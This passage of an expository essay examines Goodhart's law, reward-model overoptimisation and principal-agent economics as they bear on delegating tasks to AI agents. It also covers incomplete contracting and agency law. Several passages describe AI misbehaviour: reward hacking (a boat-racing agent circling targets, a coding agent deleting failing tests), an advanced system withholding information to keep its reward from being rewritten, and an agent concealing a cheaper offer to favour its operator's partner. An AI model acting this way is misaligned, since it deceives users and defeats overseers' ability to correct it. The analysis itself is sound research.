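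In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the world out of the range where people observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned from low towers misleads anyone who builds very high. The sacrifice of unmentioned attributes fits this category best. Utility rose with feature work between two and eight days, then fell beyond eight. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the behaviour changes sharply.

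Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. A teacher who drills pupils in test technique raises their scores without raising their knowledge as much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version for language models. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a model trained to score answers may learn to reward length. Selecting the answers it scores highly then produces longer answers that are no better.

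The fourth variant, adversarial Goodhart, requires another party with its own goals. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. A loyal agent would have understood the bounty as a request for fewer snakes, or at least would not have wanted to collect it by fraud, so this is not specification loss.

### When errors in a score stay harmless

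Noise in a measure can be a serious problem. Suppose an agent chooses among many options using a score that equals the true value plus an error. A very high score may come from a high value, a large error or both, and which is most likely depends on how often extreme values and extreme errors occur.

If value and error are independent and both follow bell curves, selecting harder for a high score keeps raising the true value of what is selected. When the variance of the value is three times that of the error, about three quarters of a very high score comes from true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call this outcome benign. Among the top-scoring options, the score becomes less and less informative about which is best, but their true value continues to rise. They prove that the same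 holds when value and error are correlated, provided both are bell-shaped and the value has the larger variance.

The outcome is different when errors have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns also have heavy tails. If true values have much lighter tails than the errors, an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if such errors are independent, the options that pass a rising acceptance threshold eventually become no better on average than a random one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the top scores correlate negatively with true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes optimisation going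 from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

Kwa and colleagues examined whether a common safeguard prevents this. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model trained to predict human ratings. To keep the language model from exploiting errors in those predictions, they penalise it for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. The penalty can fail when those errors are heavy-tailed. To raise its average reward by 1, a model only has to produce an output that scores 1,000 about once in a thousand times. Under a heavy tail, such outputs were not extremely rare to begin with, so producing them slightly more often adds almost no penalty. Average reward can therefore rise without limit while usefulness stays the same.

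They then examined two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a chat model, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed, though one plot was ambiguous. They also searched directly for strings with unusually high rewards, but found only modest rewards on extremely improbable text. Using the best string 1 per cent of the time would have raised average reward by less than 0.03 while greatly increasing KL divergence. These results are fairly reassuring, but they cover only two small or medium-sized models. The researchers could not search all possible strings, and future reward models may be different.

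The theorem for light-tailed errors also requires them to be independent of value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are. They point to earlier experiments in which training against small reward models eventually reduced quality, which their theorem rules out when errors are light-tailed and independent. In one of their counterexamples, where errors depend on value, the score is exactly right for very good and very bad options, and noisy but unbiased for ordinary ones. The highest scores then go to ordinary options whose scores are much too high, so the quality of the selected options stays ordinary however high the threshold is set.

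Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where optimisation drives the goal to its minimum, because large errors occur mainly where true value is low. In this case, a lighter tail in the error distribution makes the goal shrink faster, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. This is a single constructed example, but it shows that the tail alone is not enough to predict how optimisation will affect the goal.

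An omitted attribute that competes for resources creates this kind of dependence. In the engineering schedule, moving hours to raise the score also reduces what the score leaves out. Light-tailed errors are then no reassurance, and Kwa and colleagues themselves cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's constrained-resource model as a reason extreme optimisation may reduce utility.

### Treating means as ends

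A summary can also fail badly when it covers everything the principal cares about but places a little value on the wrong thing. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and her AI assistant has to work out why. If she enjoys vegetables, it should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) examine what happens when an agent slightly confuses means with ends.

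Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it gets no reward. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability *ε* at each step and arrives at an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward *M* and sends it back to the common state.

Let *M* = 100 and *ε* = 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step in the long run. Now suppose the proxy matches the true reward except in the intermediate state, where it gives +1 instead of −1 because people rightly see being there as progress. Under the proxy, staying there for ever earns 1 per step and moving on earns 0.99, so the agent stays. An error of 2 points, on a scale where success is worth 100, therefore leaves the agent with a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

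The general result defines the value of a state as the total reward that the best policy can expect from there on, relative to its long-run average. The proxy is a weighted mix of true reward and value, with weight *β* on value. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum weight above zero, the optimal agent ends up at −1 once *M* is large enough and *ε* small enough. They attribute this to an environment where the agent cannot return often to high-reward states but can easily return to promising states whose reward is well below average.

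The flight example had the same kind of incentive, because the agent gained points for reaching Los Angeles and lost none for leaving. The new result is that the usual way of learning rewards can produce this mistake by itself. People compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward. If people instead judge a clip by where it leads, the reward learned from unlimited comparisons of single steps equals the value function plus a constant. The agent in the three-state example then gets stuck even when *M* is only slightly above 1, provided *ε* is small.

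Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system that learned to value the one-minute successes could keep producing them indefinitely, since a cured patient leaves and brings no further reward. They expect that a well-meaning provider would notice and fix this, but the same problem might then appear at the next intermediate step. Their main theorem covers only the three-state example, and they admit that its definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings. The result is a warning about environments with those two features, but it does not show how common such environments are.

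### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two ways to restore the principal's gains, and for both they also assume that *U* and *C* are smooth, *U* is concave and *C* is convex.

One remedy is to require the agent to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, so that its instructions refer to the full state of the world. The proxy can then be the principal's own utility function with those attributes held fixed, and any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for her. The scheduling agent would leave security at two days, raise features to eight and stop at a utility of 2.77, missing the better schedule of five days on each. The larger difficulty is that the agent has to avoid affecting a long and unknown list of things, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard to implement robustly.

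The other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, the principal looks at the state of the world and sends a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the agent off. This does not help against the worst-case agent, which wrecks unmentioned attributes for tiny gains, because the principal's best guarantee is to switch that agent off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which takes resources from unmentioned attributes only to use them on mentioned ones. With such an agent, if the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small improvements in the proxy are improvements for the principal.

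At eight days of features and two of security, one more day adds about 0.125 to utility if spent on features and 0.5 if spent on security, so the manager should tell the agent to maximise security. Utility rises until the split is five and five, where the two sensitivities are equal and the guarantee ends. If she does not review the split until it reaches one day of features and nine of security, utility will have fallen to 2.20. The agent must therefore move slowly relative to the interval between reviews. The manager must also be able to observe the attributes she did not mention, and the agent must not interfere with her ability to change its objective.

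Either remedy alone may fall short of the best outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining them reaches it if the agent holds unmentioned attributes fixed and each new proxy includes the attributes that are most and least sensitive at that time. The agent then moves resources from where they matter least to where they matter most. The combination depends on the demanding assumptions of both remedies.

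Updating an objective is also less useful if training has already fixed the old one in the system. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares systems that learn plain probabilities with systems trained on a user's priorities, such as a heavier penalty for missed cases than for false alarms. Training for one set of priorities can teach a system to give nearly the same score to cases that a different user would need to tell apart, and changing the instructions later cannot recover the difference. Under conditions he specifies, learning probabilities first and applying preferences afterwards is at least as good for any decision. Building preferences into training can be better when people find it too laborious to apply their own to a list of probabilities.

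## What economics says about agents rewarded on an incomplete measure

In the theorem on omitted attributes, an agent keeps optimising as long as its score can rise. Human agents stop earlier, because effort is unpleasant and they want payment for it. Economists have used this fact to work out how much a principal loses by using an incomplete measure and how strongly she should reward performance on it.

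Jensen and Meckling (1976) introduced the concept of agency costs in *Theory of the Firm*, while studying who owns a company and who runs it. According to the entry *agency costs* in TheoryHub, an online reference on academic theories, they defined these costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding (guarantees of good conduct), and the residual loss that still arises because the two parties' interests diverge. Suppose an owner pays $20,000 for audits, her manager pays $5,000 to insure her against his own fraud, and the business still earns $30,000 less than it would under a manager who wanted exactly what she wants. The agency costs total $55,000, of which $30,000 is residual loss.

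An owner can try to reduce the residual loss by tying the manager's pay to results. But she must choose which results to count, and she can rarely count everything she cares about.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

Universities want good teaching, but a professor's career depends mostly on research. This is one of many examples in an article that management scholar Steven Kerr published in 1975 and later updated as *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995). In a blog post, *on folly of universities*, Shanbhag (2013) judges that Kerr's points about universities have since become more pressing.

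Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a survey of the economics of incentives, reports Kerr's two main explanations. People who design rewards like simple standards they can count, and they give too much weight to the parts of a job that are easy to see. Gibbons adds later cases. The food company Heinz paid its division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers delivered steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying for services before receiving them, which cost the company money. The retailer Sears paid its car mechanics out of the profits on repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. Sears abolished the plan in 1992, while California officials were preparing to close its repair business in the state.

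Cases like these are easy to collect, so they don't show how often incentive pay goes wrong. Gibbons also cites a car windscreen installation firm that switched from salaries to pay per piece. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new scheme attracted workers it suited. He regards this as an exception, since few jobs are so narrow and easy to monitor.

The managers at Heinz presumably knew that their employer wanted real growth. A fuller description of the job would not have helped, because their pay gave them a reason to ignore it, so this was not specification loss. Bad incentives and specification loss are harder to distinguish in an AI system trained on a score, because the score may be the only description of the job it ever receives.

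### Pay for one task and neglect of another

In the late 1980s, American schools were debating whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and drill the basic skills in the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a model in which both sides could be right. Earlier theory treated a job as a single task, so pay could only affect how hard someone worked. When a job has several tasks, pay also affects which tasks get attention. Prendergast (1999) gives the example of a baseball player with a bonus for home runs, who may try for one when the state of the game calls for something else.

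For a teacher who does not mind risk, and who would teach some untested skills without any bonus for it, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to

bonus = *B₁* − *B₂d*,

where *B₁* is the value of one more unit of tested teaching, *B₂* is the value of one more unit of untested teaching, and *d* is the amount of untested teaching the teacher drops for each extra unit of the tested kind. If both kinds are worth 1 and *d* is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If the untested kind is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, so the school should pay less for higher scores. Teachers could respond by letting scores fall on purpose, and in such cases the best the school can do may be to pay no bonus at all, even if the test is perfectly accurate. But if practice in the basics makes the rest easier to teach, *d* is negative and the bonus should be larger than 1.

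Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result about a homeowner hiring a building contractor. The contractor divides his time between finishing on schedule, which can be measured, and providing care and advice, which can't. They assume that an hour on either is equally tiring, that a job done without care is worthless, and that he likes working up to a certain number of hours. On a fixed fee, he works that many hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour on the schedule worth more to him than an hour of care, so he spends all his time on the schedule and the job is worthless. A fixed fee is therefore better than any contract that adds a bonus in proportion to speed, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

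This fits what people put in their contracts. Home remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, even though delays are common and disruptive. Such clauses are common in commercial building, where buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention another possible explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would nullify the clause. They also cite the electronic components industry, where the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. Their model predicts that pattern, but other theories might too.

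Weak incentive pay is only one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker and the others to a second, then reward the first strongly for results. She can also forbid activities that compete for attention, which helps most where performance is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect a salesperson on commission to have more freedom to do personal business at work than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already draws the salesperson's attention back to selling. Side constraints on an AI agent can work like these prohibitions, by ruling out an option instead of rewarding the alternative.

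### The cost of a misaligned measure

The loss from rewarding agents on a poor measure depends on the measure's direction relative to the goal. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two parameters, its risk and its distortion, meaning its misalignment with the goal. Gibbons derives a simple version of the model for two tasks.

The agent chooses efforts *a* = (*a₁*, *a₂*). The principal gets a value of *f*·*a* = *f₁a₁* + *f₂a₂*, and the measure comes out at *g*·*a* = *g₁a₁* + *g₂a₂*. Effort costs the agent |*a*|²/2, or half the sum of the two efforts squared. He receives a salary plus *b* for each unit of the measure, and neither party minds risk, so random noise in the results makes no difference. The agent maximises *b*(*g*·*a*) − |*a*|²/2, which gives

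*a* = *bg*.

He works in the direction that raises the measure, and the incentive *b* only decides how far he goes. The surplus that the two of them can share is the value minus the cost of effort,

*b*(*f*·*g*) − *b*²|*g*|²/2.

Pay drops out of this expression because it only moves money from one to the other. The surplus is largest when

*b\** = (*f*·*g*)/|*g*|² = |*f*| cos *θ* / |*g*|,

where *θ* is the angle between *f* and *g*. At that incentive the surplus is |*f*|² cos² *θ*/2. If the principal could pay for value itself, the agent would choose *a* = *f* and the surplus would be |*f*|²/2. The incomplete measure therefore costs them a share of 1 − cos² *θ*, which equals sin² *θ*.

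If a company values features and security equally but measures only features, then *f* = (1, 1), *g* = (1, 0), and the angle between them is 45 degrees.

| Incentive | Effort on features | Effort on security | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 1 (best) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
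| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Pay for value itself | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Half the surplus is lost even at the best incentive. A loyal engineer who had heard only about features would make the same choice, with the same loss. At an incentive of 2 the surplus is zero, and at 3 the two parties are worse off than if the agent had done no work. The value of the work to the company still rises with every increase in the incentive, but the last units of effort cost the agent more than they bring in, and the company has to make up the difference in salary or he will leave.

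An incentive that is 50 per cent too strong or too weak still yields three quarters of the surplus the principal could get with that measure. Small angles also do little damage. The loss is 3 per cent at 10 degrees, 25 per cent at 30 and 75 per cent at 60. The units of the measure have no effect, because if its values are a hundred times larger, the principal can make the bonus per unit a hundredth of the size.

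A measure that rewards something useless can lose as much surplus as one that leaves out something useful. With *f* = (1, 0) and *g* = (1, 1), the agent spends half his effort on a task that is worth nothing, such as padding a report. The angle between *f* and *g* is again 45 degrees and half the surplus is lost, although the best incentive is now only 0.5.

Gibbons credits Baker with clarifying that a measure is good if the actions that raise it also raise value. A close correlation with value is not enough. For example, a division's earnings and the firm's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager whose bonus depends on them has a reason to neglect the long run.

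If value depends equally on 100 tasks and the measure covers 99 of them equally, the loss in this model is 1 per cent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not guarantee a small loss when the proxy includes 99 of 100 attributes. The results differ because Gibbons's cost function for effort, as he notes, rules out tasks that compete for the agent's attention, so in the table extra work on features takes nothing away from security. The model also covers only a single period. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* finds that when agents also think about their careers, or expect good results to raise their future targets, a more misaligned measure may call for stronger performance pay rather than weaker.

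### Managers with a deliberate bias

An employer can't split a job between two workers when the job is to divide a single budget. For example, a chief executive makes one decision about how much to invest in profit and how much in environmental performance, and profit is far easier to measure. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) conclude that a firm should often appoint a chief executive who cares more about the environment than the firm itself does.

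In the model, the manager knows more than the firm about what each investment will yield. The firm pays her one bonus based on a measure of profit and another based on a measure of environmental performance, so that she will act on what she knows. The profit measure is better, so it carries the larger bonus, which tilts her decisions towards profit. Raising the environmental bonus would encourage her to improve the environmental figures without improving the environment. If the manager has a personal bias towards the environment, it offsets the tilt, and the firm can then reward profit even more strongly.

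The firm and the manager each have a preferred share of the budget to put into profit, and each bears a cost when the actual share differs from it. When all the random influences in the model are equally variable, the best manager's preferred share exceeds the firm's by

(*ρ₂* − *ρ₁*)/(3*c* + *k*).

Here *ρ₁* is the correlation between the random influences on measured and actual profit, *ρ₂* is the corresponding correlation for the environment, and *c* and *k* set how much the manager and the firm, respectively, lose from a departure from the preferred share. Suppose the firm prefers an even split, *ρ₁* is 0.9, *ρ₂* is 0.1, and *c* and *k* are both 1. The firm should then look for a manager who would put only 30 per cent into profit without bonuses.

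| Manager's own preferred share for profit | Bonus rate on profit | Bonus rate on environment | Average share for profit | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent (same as the firm) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 63 per cent | 1.152 |
| 30 per cent (biased) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 50 per cent | 1.165 |

On average, the biased manager ends up at exactly the split the firm wanted, but the improvement is modest. The firm would have a surplus of 1 with no bonuses and a manager who shares its preferences, so the bias increases the gain from incentive pay by about 9 per cent.

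Chaigneau and Sahuguet also show that a manager with the firm's own preferences is best when she has no useful private information, when the measures are unrelated to results, when they capture results perfectly, or when one of them reveals how she divided the budget. The bias is therefore useful only to counteract bonuses based on measures that are informative but flawed.

They suggest that this explains why some firms publicly commit to environmental and social goals and hire executives who believe in them, yet tie little of the executives' pay to those goals. A critic they cite calls such weak incentives window dressing. The model shows that firms could have a better reason, but it doesn't establish which explanation is true of any firm. Boettger and Greer (1994) had replied to Kerr in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve two contradictory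 goals, and that it can then be wise to reward one and hope for the other.

### What carries over to AI agents

These models describe people, so what follows about AI systems is analysis, not an experimental result.

Baker's point about correlation does not depend on the agent's psychology. Even if a score tracked quality well among past systems, a developer still has to ask what a system would do to raise it. For example, if a coding agent is scored on the share of automated tests its code passes, it can raise that share by programming carefully or by deleting the tests that fail.

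The advice to keep incentives weak is harder to apply to AI agents. It works on an employee because he weighs the bonus against his effort. A smaller reward does not restrain a program that only maximises a score, since rescaling the score leaves its choice unchanged. People's dislike of risk is another reason to keep their incentives weak. In the classic model with one task, which Gibbons also sets out, the best incentive is 1/(1 + *rσ*²*c″*), where *r* is the agent's aversion to risk, *σ*² is the noise in the results and *c″* is how fast effort becomes more unpleasant. If the agent has no aversion to risk, *r* = 0 and the best incentive is the full 1, however noisy the results are.

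AI agents may have other limits in place of tiredness and caution. A computing budget limits how much they can search, though a budget fixed in dollars may become less restrictive as computing gets cheaper. When developers train a language model with a KL penalty, the size of the reward relative to that penalty plays much the same role as *b*.

If effort were no burden to the agent in Baker's model, the company would want as much feature work as it could get, because feature work never reduces security. Tireless effort becomes dangerous when the agent goes far enough for the trade-offs to change. In the scheduling example with ten engineering days, the angle between the measure (feature time) and the direction that most increases the company's utility is 45 degrees at two days each of features and security. It is 76 degrees at eight days of features and two of security, and 84 degrees at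 nine and one. The formula assumes a constant angle, so it gives a reasonable estimate of the loss only for an agent that stays close to the starting point. People tend to stay there because they tire, but a system that can keep going may not, and an angle measured at the start would then understate the loss.

A developer might also copy the idea of a deliberate bias. She could train a coding agent hard on passing tests and separately train it to care more about security than the company does. This may be easier than finding a human manager with the right tastes, if training can produce a bias of a chosen size. She would still need to know how good each measure is, and she lacks that information when a summary omits something by accident. A bias of the wrong size, or one with no opposing incentive, would be another misaligned objective.

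The contractor on a fixed fee may be the more useful model for an AI agent. He follows the homeowner's wishes because he has nothing to gain by doing otherwise. An agent that acts on an instruction, with no score to maximise, might do the same, provided its training left it with no competing aim. But the homeowner still has to tell the contractor how to divide his time, and she can't list every detail that needs care.

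## The case for incomplete instructions read in context

The homeowner leaves out most of those details and usually gets a decent job anyway. She does not tell the contractor to keep paint off the carpet or to lock up when he leaves, because any contractor knows that customers expect it. Some writers on delegation start from cases like this. They accept that every instruction is incomplete and expect good results when the agent reads instructions in light of the surrounding laws, customs and shared assumptions.

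### Why contracts have gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward that a designer gives an AI system to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation, so that the agent would always do best by doing what the principal wants. Economists and legal scholars have held for decades that people can rarely write such a contract. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

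The paper collects the reasons for such gaps and looks for a counterpart to each in the design of AI systems. The hurricane example below comes from the paper, and the other pea examples are illustrative.

| Reason for the gap | In a contract for peas | In an AI system's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody foresaw the event | Neither party thought of a hurricane | The designer did not foresee a side effect |
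| Thinking and drafting cost too much | A clause for every kind of weather would cost more than the peas | The designer chose not to find and code every contingency |
| No court could check the term | Nobody can prove whether the farmer did his best | Engineers do not know how to train a system on that goal |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | They will settle next year's price after the harvest | The designer plans to revise the reward later |
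| The parties leave the gap to a third party | A court will decide what counts as fresh | Someone with better information will decide later |
| One side gains from silence | The farmer keeps quiet about his failing pump | The designer hides data that would mislead the system |

OpenAI ran into the first problem when it rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. The system scored highly by circling the targets and never finished the race. Driving illustrates the third problem. A designer can reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is much harder to reward the small courtesies that keep traffic moving.

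The parallel is weakest for strategic silence, because designers and machines do not bargain over rewards. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention the worrying possibility that an advanced system that predicted people would rewrite its reward might withhold information from them to keep the old one.

Some gaps make sense even when the parties could fill them. A traveller who has not seen the fares may reasonably wait to decide how long a journey she will accept. The designer of an AI system can also put off a decision until she knows more, but releasing the system in the meantime is risky. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward.

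Someone still has to decide what happens when a contract does not cover a situation. In economic theory, the best arrangement is often to make one party the owner, who then decides and keeps the profit. The AI counterpart is to reward a system for the whole business's results as well as for its own task. A system that labels photographs for a social network might also earn reward from advertising revenue and lose it for bad publicity. That would penalize the system for some offensive errors, but advertising revenue and publicity are also proxies, and adding them still leaves the reward incomplete.

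### Terms that nobody wrote down

Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and its reward depends only on how many boxes it delivers. If a vase of water is later placed in its path, the robot knocks the vase over because the reward includes no penalty for breaking it. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though the worker's contract doesn't mention vases either.

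Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to implied terms, the unwritten obligations that courts and custom add to a contract. A worker who breaks the vase may lose the job, have to pay for it, get a bad reputation among other employers or feel ashamed. Implied terms also protect her, since she does not have to finish the work if the employer locks her out. Both sides know that an outsider would fill the gaps in roughly this way, so they are willing to rely on a short contract.

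The booking agent that knew the usual mix of travellers had a similar advantage. When a principal and her agent share background knowledge like this, she only has to state where her wishes differ from what people would assume. But this knowledge doesn't help a traveller with unusual preferences, such as one who values an hour at $500, so she has to state them.

A fixed list of norms would not be enough for an AI agent. Nobody minds if an agent breaks a vase while moving boxes of medical equipment that injured people urgently need, but the patients will mind very much if the vase is sacred and they believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing all such norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They argue that the agent would instead have to predict whether the people around it would judge an action wrong in the circumstances,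 and count that judgement against the action when choosing what to do.

Children between two and three understand that a rule can hold in one context and not in another. Guilt and shame make people count disapproval against an action, even when the disapproval is only imagined. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system could do something similar by assigning a loss to any action it expects the community to condemn. This differs from learning one person's preferences, because the system has to learn how a group judges behaviour.

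In the flight example, custom would probably rule out the 70-hour itinerary D. Few human travel agents would book it just because the request said "cheapest" without checking first. Custom would not rule out A, which many people would accept, although B suits this traveller better. So implied terms seem better at preventing extreme results than at finding the best option.

That protection still matters a lot, because the unlimited losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem come from pushing an omitted attribute to an extreme. A professional custom of doing some security work every week would act like the contractual minimum in the scheduling example.

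### When an imperfect agent is good enough

Even an agent that knows the local customs will fill some gaps wrongly, so the principal has to decide whether she is still better off using it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) set out how she should weigh this. She compares the result she expects from acting herself with what she expects from the agent, given how close its values are to hers, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the range of problems and options open to it. People already make this kind of comparison when they hire a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay.

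The framework is about agents whose values differ from those of the people they act for, but it also applies to a loyal agent with a poor summary of what someone wants. An agent that takes "cheapest" literally makes the same bookings as one that places no value on the traveller's time.

Universal delegation means being willing to hand over any decision at all. Herrmann and colleagues prove that it requires near-perfect alignment. Let *k* stand for a combination of beliefs and values that the agent may turn out to have, *vₖ* for its utility function in that case, and *u* for the principal's. She does at least as well by delegating every possible decision exactly when, for every *k* and every pair of options *a* and *b*,

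E[*u*(*a*) | *k*] > E[*u*(*b*) | *k*] implies Eₖ[*vₖ*(*a*)] > Eₖ[*vₖ*(*b*)].

The left side is how she compares the options after learning *k*, and the right side is how the agent compares them by its own beliefs and values. So whenever she would prefer one option after learning what drives the agent, the agent must prefer it too. The agent may know much more than she does, provided she would defer to that knowledge. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and values, and that any two options can be combined, with one applying in some circumstances and the other in the rest.

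An example from the paper shows how strict this is. A ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and Alice thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent. She can leave the purchase to a forecaster who shares her values but is far too cautious, giving a 60 per cent chance of rain before every wet day and 40 per cent before every dry one. If the ticket costs less than 40 cents or more than 60, the forecaster does what Alice would have done alone. Between those prices, the forecaster buys only before wet days, which is better than Alice could do herself. She can therefore delegate this purchase whatever the price.

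Suppose someone offers a 90-cent ticket only on days when the forecaster says 60 per cent. Alice, who knows the forecaster's record, would buy it and gain 10 cents every time. The forecaster would refuse, since a 60 per cent chance of $1 does not justify paying 90 cents. So Alice can't delegate every decision to this forecaster. The proof of the theorem constructs a decision of this kind for any disagreement between principal and agent.

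Small differences in values have the same effect. Suppose an agent values the traveller's time at $15 an hour, when she values it at $20. It picks B from the four itineraries, as she would. But it would refuse to spend $17 to save her an hour, although the trade would leave her $3 better off. It therefore fails the test for universal delegation.

She might still be wise to use it for flights. If the itineraries it finds never differ by more than 10 hours, its error of $5 an hour can't cost her more than $50 a trip. If one of those itineraries is always at least $60 better for her than the best she would find herself, the agent is worth using on every trip. Herrmann and colleagues call this context-specific delegation. The principal hands over a particular kind of decision, or accepts the agent's average performance on the decisions she expects to arise. Either can be rational even if the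 agent is moderately misaligned.

In another of their examples, Alice and Bob agree completely and differ only in which boxes they can reach. Each is given one of their reachable boxes at random and either opens it and takes what is inside or leaves it closed and gets nothing. They know what a box might contain but not what it does, so they leave it closed if the average value of the possible contents is negative.

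| Box | Possible contents, equally likely | Average if opened | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Alice and Bob |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Alice and Bob |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Alice and Bob |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob |

Alice gets 0.67 per box on average if she acts herself and 1.90 if Bob acts for her. She gains from hiring him at any fee below 1.23 a box, even though his wish for a fee conflicts with her interests. The conflict is mild because the fee does not change which boxes Bob opens. Herrmann and colleagues add that she might even gain from an agent trying to harm her, if the worst option available to it were better than the best one available to her.

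They also point out that greater reach can make things much worse, as the wider flight search did for the traveller. Reach helps Alice because Bob knows what she wants and the extra boxes are good.

To use this method, a principal needs estimates of the agent's values, its accuracy and the problems it will meet. She can form these by trial and error when the task is frequent and the stakes are low, but Herrmann and colleagues warn that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise. They also assume that both parties maximise expected utility, which they concede is rarely true in practice, particularly for AI systems built on neural networks.

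### What agency law offers

Courts have dealt with incomplete instructions for centuries. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The user has not named the platform, the customers or the acceptable ways of selling to them. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American agency law, a human agent in this position must reasonably infer what the principal wants, and sometimes must also ask.

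The resulting freedom to act is called implied authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day for no more than $100. A private carrier charges $95 and the postal service $75. If the postal service has been unreliable lately, an agent who pays the $95 has probably acted within his authority. If he spends $150, he may have to cover the extra $50.

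The limits of implied authority depend on circumstances. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. Just after an outbreak of bird flu, an agent would have to weigh a high price against coming back without a staple food, so the purchase may not be the obvious error it looks like.

Agency law also imposes a duty of loyalty, which forbids an agent to profit secretly from the job, help the other side of a deal or misuse confidential information. According to the *Restatement*, this duty lets principals leave these prohibitions out of their instructions. However, a loyal agent may still not know what the principal likes.

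Riedl and Desai worry that an AI agent may be loyal to the company that runs it. In their example, a user asks for an item under $500, and the agent finds it for $450 and for $425. It buys the $450 one because the company has a deal with that seller, and it doesn't tell the user about the other offer. They note that the rules OpenAI published in February 2025 ranked a platform's instructions above a developer's, and both above the user's. If the agent knew that the user would prefer to pay $425, the problem is divided loyalty rather than specification loss, and a more detailed request would not necessarily fix it.

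Kolt observes that translating the duty of loyalty into software is, on some level, the alignment problem. So agency law gives engineers a standard, but they still have to work out how to meet it.

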